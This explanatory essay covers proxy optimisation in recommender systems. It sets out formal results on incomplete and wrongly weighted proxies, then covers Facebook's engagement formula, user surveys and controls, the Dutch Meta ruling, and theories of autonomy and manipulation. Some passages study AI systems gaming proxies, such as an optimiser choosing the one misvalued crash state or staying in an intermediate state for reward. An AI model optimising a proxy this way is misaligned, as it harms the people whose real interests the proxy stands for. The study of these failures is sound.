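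### When losses have no limit

With floors of zero, the recommender's utility stops falling at 14.1. Theorem 2 is about unlimited losses and needs stronger conditions. It concerns the set of states that are affordable and have at least some given utility u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose that, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. Then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this result.

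In another of Neth's examples, the loss grows as the floor on the omitted value is lowered. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, but the system maximises only x, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Lowering y lets x rise, but never above about 4.32. If y can't fall below zero, the system ends with a true utility of about 4.25. With a floor of −10 it ends at about −5.7, and with a floor of −100, at about −95.7. The recommender example can't produce such losses because its constraint uses squares, so −7 takes up as much of the budget as 7.

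Neth has two objections to this theorem. First, it shows only that a proxy would leave people worse off than before if the floors were low enough, not that it actually does. In his example, a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a utility of 4, so with floors of zero the proxy improves it slightly. Second, the compactness condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, though a proxy can clearly do damage in such a world.

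He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the system ends up worse off than it began. Actual Balance seems to describe most real worries about proxies better, since it doesn't require infinite losses. It is sufficient but not necessary for a worse outcome. The recommender above could lose all its diversity and still, with the right mix of the other three attributes, reach a utility of 17.3, above its starting value of 16. Actual Balance therefore fails there, but the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1 because well-being also falls to zero.

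These results all concern the long run. They give no estimate of how soon a proxy will start to do harm, and real companies change their objectives long before the optimisation converges.

### A proxy with one wrong value

Designers might hope to do better by testing a proxy against human judgement and rejecting it if the two disagree too often. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how strict such a test would have to be. The simplest version has a finite number |X| of possible states. Humans give each state a value f between 0 and 1, the system has its own values g, and the test passes g if f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states.

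They call g catastrophic if, as the system's power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value falls to that of the worst possible state. If humans consider no state perfect (f is always below 1) and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when

β ≥ 1/|X|

The proof constructs g by copying the human values f and changing the value of the worst state to 1. This g is wrong about only one state, but a powerful optimiser will choose that state. If β is smaller than 1/|X|, only f itself passes.

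One example is a railway junction where software controls two switches as two trains approach. Humans want both trains to go straight, but would rather have one turn than both, because the trains will crash if both turn.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
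| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three of the four settings, but the fourth matters more the harder the system optimises. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(kg), where k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, about 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand.

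The condition is looser if humans regard some states as perfect. If f takes at least three different values, the threshold then becomes the number of perfect states plus one, divided by |X|, because a catastrophic g must assign wrong values to all the perfect states as well as the worst one. In a continuous world, some catastrophic g will pass however strict the test is, because a designer can always add a spike at the worst point that is too thin for the test to detect.

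These worst-case results establish that a catastrophic proxy exists among those that pass the test, but they don't give the probability that training would produce it. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not very natural and that, with a strong test, they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned. A switch controller that had learned to value two trains going straight would need a strange reason to value a crash even more. The results are more worrying when an optimiser searches through very many options and nobody has checked the unusual ones. Cross and colleagues see them as an argument for limiting how hard a system optimises, for example with "quantilisers", which pick from the better options instead of always choosing the very best.

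### A crude proxy that mentions everything

Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. It does not cover proxies that merely correlate with the target, or proxies that include every attribute that matters but weight them wrongly. For example, if true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer might simply use x + y. The model's silence on wrongly weighted proxies is an important gap, because a designer who accepts Theorem 1 will naturally try to put every attribute into the objective.

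Cross and colleagues study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute that humans care about but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. They prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy drives utility down to η or below if and only if there is a state where utility is at most η and no attribute can be raised without lowering another. (Strictly, this state may also lie at the limit of what is possible.) In their example, a restaurant's software accounts for both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. With some proxy that rises with both, the software will still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

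In the recommender example, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) has both properties for η = 10, so optimising a proxy that rewards diversity and well-being can still leave nothing but revenue. More ordinary mistakes do less damage. If the proxy gives A and B twice the weight of C and D, the system settles at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where utility is 19.0 out of a possible 20. At seven times the weight, utility is back at its starting value of 16, and at ten times it is about 15.5.

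The theorem therefore only partly answers Neth's point. It shows that naming every attribute is not enough to rule out a very bad result, but not that the simple, equally weighted proxy he had in mind would produce one, since the proof constructs a proxy to fit whichever bad state one chooses. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, one would need to know how proxies arise to say how likely a bad one is.

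A proxy can also reward something that matters only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach a valuable end through an intermediate state. Reaching the end gives a large reward M, after which the system must wait a long time before it can earn anything else. The proxy is correct except that it gives M/20 for every step the system spends in the intermediate state. If the wait lasts 100 steps, pursuing the end earns roughly M/100 per step, so the system scores higher on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state and never reaching the end. This result depends on a long wait, but many social goods have a similar structure. For instance, comments on a post may help people become closer, but a feed rewarded for each comment has no incentive to favour conversations that do.

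### Changing the proxy along the way

In the recommender example, the designers chose a proxy that was good at first, but keeping it caused problems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider a designer who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the system off.

Which attributes should the new proxy contain? They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra cost:

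sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender, each sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity and well-being about 0.07, so a proxy made of the first two is correct. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. Once revenue and engagement quality have reached 6, with diversity and well-being at about 3.7, the second pair has the higher sensitivity, and the designer should switch to a proxy made of those two.

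They show that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, and assigns them the same value as the designer does, then any increase in the proxy near the current state is also an increase in utility. By updating the proxy often enough, the designer can take a series of small steps that each increase utility. This guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In this example that point is also the best possible state, but in general it need not be. To be sure of reaching the best state, the designer also has to keep the system from affecting any attribute outside the current proxy, which is itself a difficult problem.

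The assumptions are demanding. Utility and cost must have a convenient shape, with diminishing returns. The system must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and must not interfere with them. It must also be efficient, lowering diversity only when this increases revenue or engagement. Without the efficiency assumption, the best the designer can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the system off immediately.

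Neth objects most strongly to how much the designer has to know. Working out sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and utility itself, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest policy of optimising the best proxy available, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better one. The designer then only has to judge whether life is getting better or worse, but even that can be hard, because harm may be delayed or caused by other events.

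### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interactions between friends and family over "businesses, brands, and media" (CJR, 2021). He said research had found that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

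Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave.

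To measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, the company used a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary of the leaked weights, gives 15 to 30 points for a comment, depending on its length. The points as reported did not depend on whether the commenters were consoling a friend or insulting each other.

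The change mostly worked by its own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 indicated that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one internal memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

The evidence about what the points left out was less favourable. When data scientists surveyed users in summer 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive material was doing best. One list mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.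 But Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares" and concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material had made angry voices louder.

Publishers and politicians had also adapted their posts to earn more points under the formula. According to a 2019 internal report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't include this kind of adaptation, because only the system acts on the world in it.

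Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Stone's point is fair but limited. The political parties were describing their own behaviour and had reasons to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period began in autumn 2017, before the change, and followed clashes over Catalan independence. The internal findings are stronger evidence that the formula rewarded anger than that it made society angrier.

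Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions caused a separate argument. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook had counted each reaction as five likes since 2017. One staff member warned that this could bring more controversial content into feeds, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Critics thought the headline unfair. Techdirt objected in *Let Me Rewrite That For You* that the weight applied to all five new emojis, including "love", and the Cato Institute noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry".

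Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, but were just as active. So the weight of a rarely used emoji apparently did affect what people saw. Facebook also seems to have made this improvement without a loss elsewhere, which a system at the limit of its resources can't do in the formal models.

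Other revisions met more resistance. Facebook's formula boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health topics also reduced false content, and the company made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But she wrote that he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was judging corrections to its proxy by their effect on that same proxy, so it would act on evidence that the proxy was failing only if the fix did little to lower MSI.

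In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects, the downsides of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits. The tests were part of a wider effort to show less politics, which the company began after asking users what they wanted.

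## Can people tell the system what they value?

Facebook began to show less politics after asking its users what they wanted. Platforms have several ways to ask users what they want instead of guessing from clicks. In an item survey, users answer a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. In a value questionnaire, they report how much things like tradition or success matter to them. Direct controls are buttons and settings that change what a feed shows next, such as "see less like this", a list of muted words or a switch to newest-first order. A plain-language instruction is a written request that a language model applies to each post.

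| Channel | What it captures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item survey | A considered opinion of one post | A moment of some users' time, and a model to predict everyone else's answers | The effect of the feed as a whole |
| Value questionnaire | Priorities that hold across many situations | Dozens of questions per person | Whether people who hold a value want to read about it |
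| Direct control | A specific wish about future posts | The user's effort to find, understand and reset it | The wishes of the many people who never touch it |
| Plain-language instruction | Conditions and exceptions that no menu offers | The effort of writing, and a model that reads every post | Wishes that people can't put into words |

All four collect stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. These aren't automatically truer than revealed preferences, because people can give the answer that sounds respectable or forget how much they enjoy gossip. But if users' answers differ from what a ranking selects for them, the designers need to explain the difference.

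### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a difference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while covering the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

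The newest-first list was the baseline because it reflects whom people have chosen to follow. If the ranked list is angrier, people's choice to follow angry accounts can't fully explain the difference. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings in the newest-first list varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

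| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
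| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking was barely better than no ranking at giving people tweets they said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. These results fit the explanation that an impulsive system 1 keeps people scrolling, but they don't prove it. Readers also reported being slightly happier with the ranked tweets, and a few excellent tweets might bring people back even if the average tweet is no better.

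The researchers then simulated a timeline that followed users' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user answered "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each user's ten highest. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those Twitter's ranking chose. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This would happen if Democrats, for example, said no to attacks on Democrats and yes to attacks on Republicans. Milli and colleagues therefore warn that ranking by stated preference could reinforce what people already believe.

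The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. Some users might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained any. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, so the researchers also tried breaking ties by putting tweets without out-group hostility first, instead of at random. This greatly reduced the hostile content without adding tweets from the reader's own side. The change added a goal that users had not stated, but it overruled none of their answers.

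The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the comparison covers only one moment. Over a longer period, ranking changes what people post and whom they follow, so it also changes the newest-first baseline. The reduction in hostility comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the comparisons in the table, which the researchers registered in advance.

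### What platforms have learned from surveys

A company that wants to use such answers needs them for billions of posts. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) used a day-long workshop to collect what practitioners knew about this. The 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms were already surveying users about individual items and using models to predict the answers. Much of the evidence is leaked Facebook documents and statements by unnamed platforms, so outsiders can't check all of it.

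Surveys can represent users better than likes and comments do, because a platform can survey a random sample, whereas a small, active minority produces most engagement. But the platform must then predict everyone else's answers, and those predictions can be inaccurate. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms said that the same model performed differently on different material, such as cats and politics.

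Wording also changes the answers. People answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They rarely give less than a 4 on five-point scales, so YouTube has used a scale with four positive options, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose the wording to get the answers they are looking for. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have looked for questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality, and can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to demote content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

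Even weak predictions can be useful when a system ranks a very large number of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with users staying on the platform long term, but the participants knew of no clear public evidence for this.

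Other non-engagement signals measure the quality of a post regardless of who sees it, such as whether it is spam or clickbait. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer of these signals. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. Similarly, when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but recovered within three months. Companies typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change, so a company that relied on them could reject improvements that reduce engagement at first but later make up the loss.

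Asking people about their lives as a whole is harder still. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the "meaningful social interactions" change that was supposed to help them. It compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Even large changes to a ranking usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over several weeks or months. Cunningham and colleagues caution against concluding that feeds have no effect on well-being, since a single experiment can't capture how publishers adapt or what happens over years. But a well-being survey probably won't show a company whether a small change to its feed helped.

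### Ranking a feed by nineteen values

Item surveys record whether people want a post but not why. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that starts from the reasons. They used Schwartz's 19 basic values, which also served for the study of how differently people read the values in posts. The language model GPT-4o gives each post a score v from 0 to 6 on every value, where 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it. The user gives each value a weight w between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The post's score is the dot product of the two lists:

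score = w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

A user might set caring to 1, tradition to 0.25, achievement to −0.5 and every other value to 0. If a post in which a newly promoted colleague thanks her mentor is rated 3 for caring and 5 for achievement, it scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A post about a grandmother's recipe, rated 2 for caring and 4 for tradition, scores 2 + 1 = 3 and ranks higher. If the user changes achievement to 0.5, the promotion post scores 5.5 and ranks first. Platforms use the same weighted sum to rank posts for engagement, but here values replace predicted clicks and the user chooses the weights.

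The scores depend on how the model interprets each post. GPT-4o's ratings of 4,562 posts differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while individual raters differed from the consensus of the other raters by 1.07 points. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average American rater, though not for everyone.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took posts from each person's own X feed and ranked them by one of that person's top values. Participants saw the first 20 posts of this ranking next to the first 20 in X's order, without labels, and said which feed contained more of the value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Each person did this for four values, and 36.8% got all four right, compared with about 6% expected by guessing. Participants chose the right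 feed in 89.7% of trials for caring, but in 47.1% for interpersonal conformity, shown as "respect" in the interface. The conformity result is no better than chance, though it comes from only 17 trials.

In the second experiment, 250 people had a slider for each of 19 values. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. Those who had changed exactly one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, and those who had changed more succeeded in 61.5%. Among people who changed more than one, the number of sliders they changed made no clear difference.

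These rates include lucky guesses. If people either recognise their feed or flip a coin, a success rate of 61.5% means that they recognised it in only 23% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the remaining 77%. The same calculation gives recognition rates of about 45% for a single slider and 52% for the first experiment. These figures are only a rough guide, because people's hunches are probably better than a coin flip. Still, someone who carefully balances several values may often be unable to tell that their choices had any effect.

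People's slider settings also differed from their questionnaire results. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the two was 0.39, a clear but loose relationship. A person can value achievement in their own life without wanting to read about other people's promotions, so a platform that set the sliders from a questionnaire would misjudge some users. The slider settings may also be unreliable, since some participants with all the sliders complained of having too many options.

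The order of posts in the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs were in the same order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. A low tau isn't enough to show that, because sorting the posts alphabetically would probably also give a value near zero. Their comparison of content is more informative. X's feeds scored highest on pleasure and novelty, and users' settings raised the scores for values concerned with other people's welfare more than for those concerned with wealth and status. But GPT-4o supplied the scores for both the ranking and this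 comparison, so its mistakes would affect both.

Recognising a feed is also different from benefiting from it. The main measure was whether participants could correctly identify, in a single session, which feed matched their settings. It's unknown whether they would choose such a feed over X's after a month, or be better off if they did. Recognition is still a reasonable first test, because a control is of little use if nobody can detect its effects.

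### Why most people leave the settings alone

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. On Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked timeline. Young users told Meta that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming". Placing controls on every post and prompting people to use them can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold.

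Low uptake could mean that people are content, that they don't know about the control or that using it isn't worth the effort. A 2021 Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, helps to separate these explanations. It concerned a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to switch the setting on, 0.72% did, but when it was on by default, 35% kept it, a share almost fifty times as large. This suggests that about 65% switched it off, so users do act when a default annoys them enough. The remaining third apparently accepted either default, so the company's choice determined whether they saw like counts.

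A menu that almost nobody opens does little directly for most users' autonomy. It may still matter to the few who need it, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants no diet videos. Feedback from a few users can also improve the ranking for everyone else. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on rare negative signals, including clicks on the small X that removes a post. Ranking with the model raised users' answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

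The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, and outside tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let people write their own. This moves most of the effort from the reader to the feed's author. Someone who wants a calmer feed can look for an existing one, without learning what a long list of sliders does. But they then have to trust the author's judgement, much as they would otherwise trust a platform's.

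Plain-language instructions might be another way to reduce the effort. They could also express conditions that sliders can't. For example, a user could ask for posts that express caring and concern for society's security, but only when the subject is politics. Workshop participants hoped that a language-model assistant would solve low uptake, but they pointed out that people who won't press a button may not write a sentence either, and that the assistant would need to know enough about each post to follow the instruction. Cunningham and colleagues describe this part of the discussion as much more speculative than the rest.

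### A legal right to switch off profiling

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes some controls compulsory. Article 27 requires all online platforms to provide basic transparency about their recommenders, and Article 38 requires the very largest to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Profiling roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Where there are several versions, Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users choose between them and change their choice, using a control that is direct and easy to reach.

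Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but in September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because the option was hard to find and didn't stay on. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, the option was behind a logo, and users who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom used a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was to vote on 29 October.

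The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the platforms did not sufficiently let Dutch citizens make "free and autonomous choices". *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that selecting a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, so it makes no sense to treat a tap on another part of the app as a deliberate decision to undo it. The court also reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It found breaches of Articles 27(3) and 38, and ordered Meta to keep a user's choice until the user changes it and to make the option easy to reach on the pages where it had been hard to find. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

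Meta argued that any order should end after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri infers from these two arguments that the company did not intend to comply at all. That seems too strong, because lawyers often offer fallback arguments that are inconsistent with each other, and a higher court suspended the order until the end of the year, implicitly accepting that two weeks was unrealistic. But Meta's estimate was also much too long. It introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users were to wait until mid-March.

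In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judgment does not settle what the Digital Services Act requires, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law and said it would raise them in full proceedings. Most of the appeal was about whether the case was still urgent after the election. Bits of Freedom lost its argument about the small downward arrow that opens Instagram's menu of feeds, which the judges thought users would understand. The judges did not consider the missing features because the group had attached no claim to that complaint, so the order doesn't stop Meta from making the alternative feed less convenient in other ways.

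A Meta spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA", according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. Bits of Freedom reported in May that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. The court had not ruled by the end of July, when Fabbri described the case. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, and the European Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, had not yet explained in detail what Article 27(3) requires.

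Under the order, someone who opens Instagram ten times a day has to choose the feed without profiling once instead of ten times. Repeating the choice had little purpose except to wear people down. The profiled feed is still the default, however, and Meta's experience with hidden likes suggests that the default will matter more for most people than the position of a menu. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

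The right is also narrow, because it lets people refuse a prediction but not say what they value instead. Newest-first order also has drawbacks. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to it in 2020, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The platforms' normal rankings included measures of quality as well as engagement, so a user who wanted to avoid ranking by engagement but keep the filter for unreliable sources could not do so with a single switch.

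### When one user's choices affect others

Some controls also affect what other people see. Platforms treat reports and blocks as evidence about a post, so a group can make an opponent's post less visible by reporting it together. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues found in 2019 that Twitter users were deliberately using such tools to benefit themselves or a cause. Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms respond by capping the effect of these signals or giving users trust scores. The company then decides whose complaints count. This may be unavoidable, because counting every complaint equally would let the best-organised group decide instead.

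Choices about one's own feed can also affect other people, though less directly. If many voters removed all criticism of their own party from their feeds, public debate would suffer, even though each of them got what they asked for. But a uniform rule wouldn't suit everyone, because some people want to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others want to see the misinformation their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it.

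Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits on how much users can change their feeds, though they do not claim to settle how platforms, communities and users should share control. A platform could measure how common a value such as tolerance is in everyone's feeds and let each person move their own feed only within a set range of that distribution. If the range ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile, for instance, a user who set tolerance to −1 would still see as much of it as the feed at the 10th percentile contains. They propose drawing on democratic methods to set these bounds and acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same tools to force its values on people.

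A minimum set as a percentile depends on what everyone else sees, so it would fall if most people turned tolerance down. A fixed minimum would avoid this, but someone would have to justify the number. Individual settings seem right for choosing whether to read about recipes or promotions, but they are a poor way to decide how widely a threat or a false rumour may spread, because the people it harms may have no say in the settings of those who spread it.

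## When does a recommender undermine its users' autonomy?

A feed can change what its users want over time, which researchers call a preference shift. Surveys and sliders record only what a user wants at the time, so if the platform later asks whether the feed is any good, users will judge it by preferences that the feed may have helped to shape.

Whether a feed undermines someone's autonomy depends on what makes a value that person's own, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about this. Suppose Martin installs a news app to follow his town council. The ranking model learns that he lingers on angry political commentary and puts more of it at the top. Six months later, he reads this commentary for an hour every evening and no longer opens stories about the council, but he says he likes the app.

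### Endorsement, history, power and need

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are set apart by having desires about their own desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. On this account, the app undermines Martin's autonomy if he closes it each night wishing he didn't want to read such things. It doesn't if he is glad to be angry because he thinks he now sees how bad things are. But months of commentary may have caused both his anger and his gladness about it.

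The philosopher John Christman therefore asks how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it, provided that nothing has impaired her ability to reflect. To apply this test, someone could show Martin a log of the headlines that the app tried on him and the kinds it kept using because he stayed longer. If he then disowned his taste for commentary, the feed had undermined his autonomy even though he was content. It had not if he didn't mind, as people don't mind learning that they support a football team because of where their father grew up. The test is difficult to apply because six months of angry commentary might have impaired Martin's ability to reflect, and somebody has to judge whether it has.

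On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he does as he pleases every day, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. By this standard, Martin's feed is objectionable on the day he installs the app, before his tastes have changed, if the company can alter the ranking as it likes and he can neither challenge it nor easily leave. Enforceable rights would help where kinder managers would not. A Dutch court order, for example, stops Meta from resetting a user's choice of feed. But a newspaper editor also changes the front page at will, so domination has to come in degrees, and how hard it is to leave is probably the best guide to how serious it is.

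In psychology, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats autonomy as one of three basic needs, along with competence and close relationships. People meet this need when they feel that they act willingly and not under pressure, so gladly following a friend's advice counts as autonomous. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, which has 24 statements rated from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). Four concern satisfied autonomy, such as feeling that one's decisions reflect what one really wants, and four concern frustrated autonomy, such as feeling forced to do things. This account is the easiest to test, because a company could give these statements to users randomly assigned to two rankings. But the scale asks about life in general, and changes to a ranking barely affect such broad measures.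 Martin, who is happy with the app, would probably score well no matter how his taste developed.

The same feed can therefore pass some of the four tests and fail others. As long as Martin is content, he has no complaint under Frankfurt's test or the questionnaire, but he may have one under Christman's test. Under Pettit's test, he has the same complaint as every other user, including those whose tastes never changed.

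### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Martin might complain more specifically that the app manipulated him. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence, which steers a person's decisions without their awareness. This definition supports Martin's complaint, because he can see that the app shows him angry commentary but not that the ranking selected each headline for its likely effect on him.

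Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that manipulation need not be hidden. A person can understand how an influence works and still fall for it. Someone who has read about autoplay may well watch the next episode anyway. If manipulation had to be hidden, the company could end it by printing "we chose these headlines to keep you reading" above the feed, yet Martin would probably spend his evenings the same way. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that openly exploiting a weakness is wrong for some other reason. The objection still matters for remedies, because transparency rules do little for a user who already knows about the influence.

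Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as a deliberate change of someone's preferences by an outside party, without the person's permission. The word "deliberate" fits a recommender badly. If angry readers read more, a system that learns to maximise reading time can make Martin angry without anyone at the company intending it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

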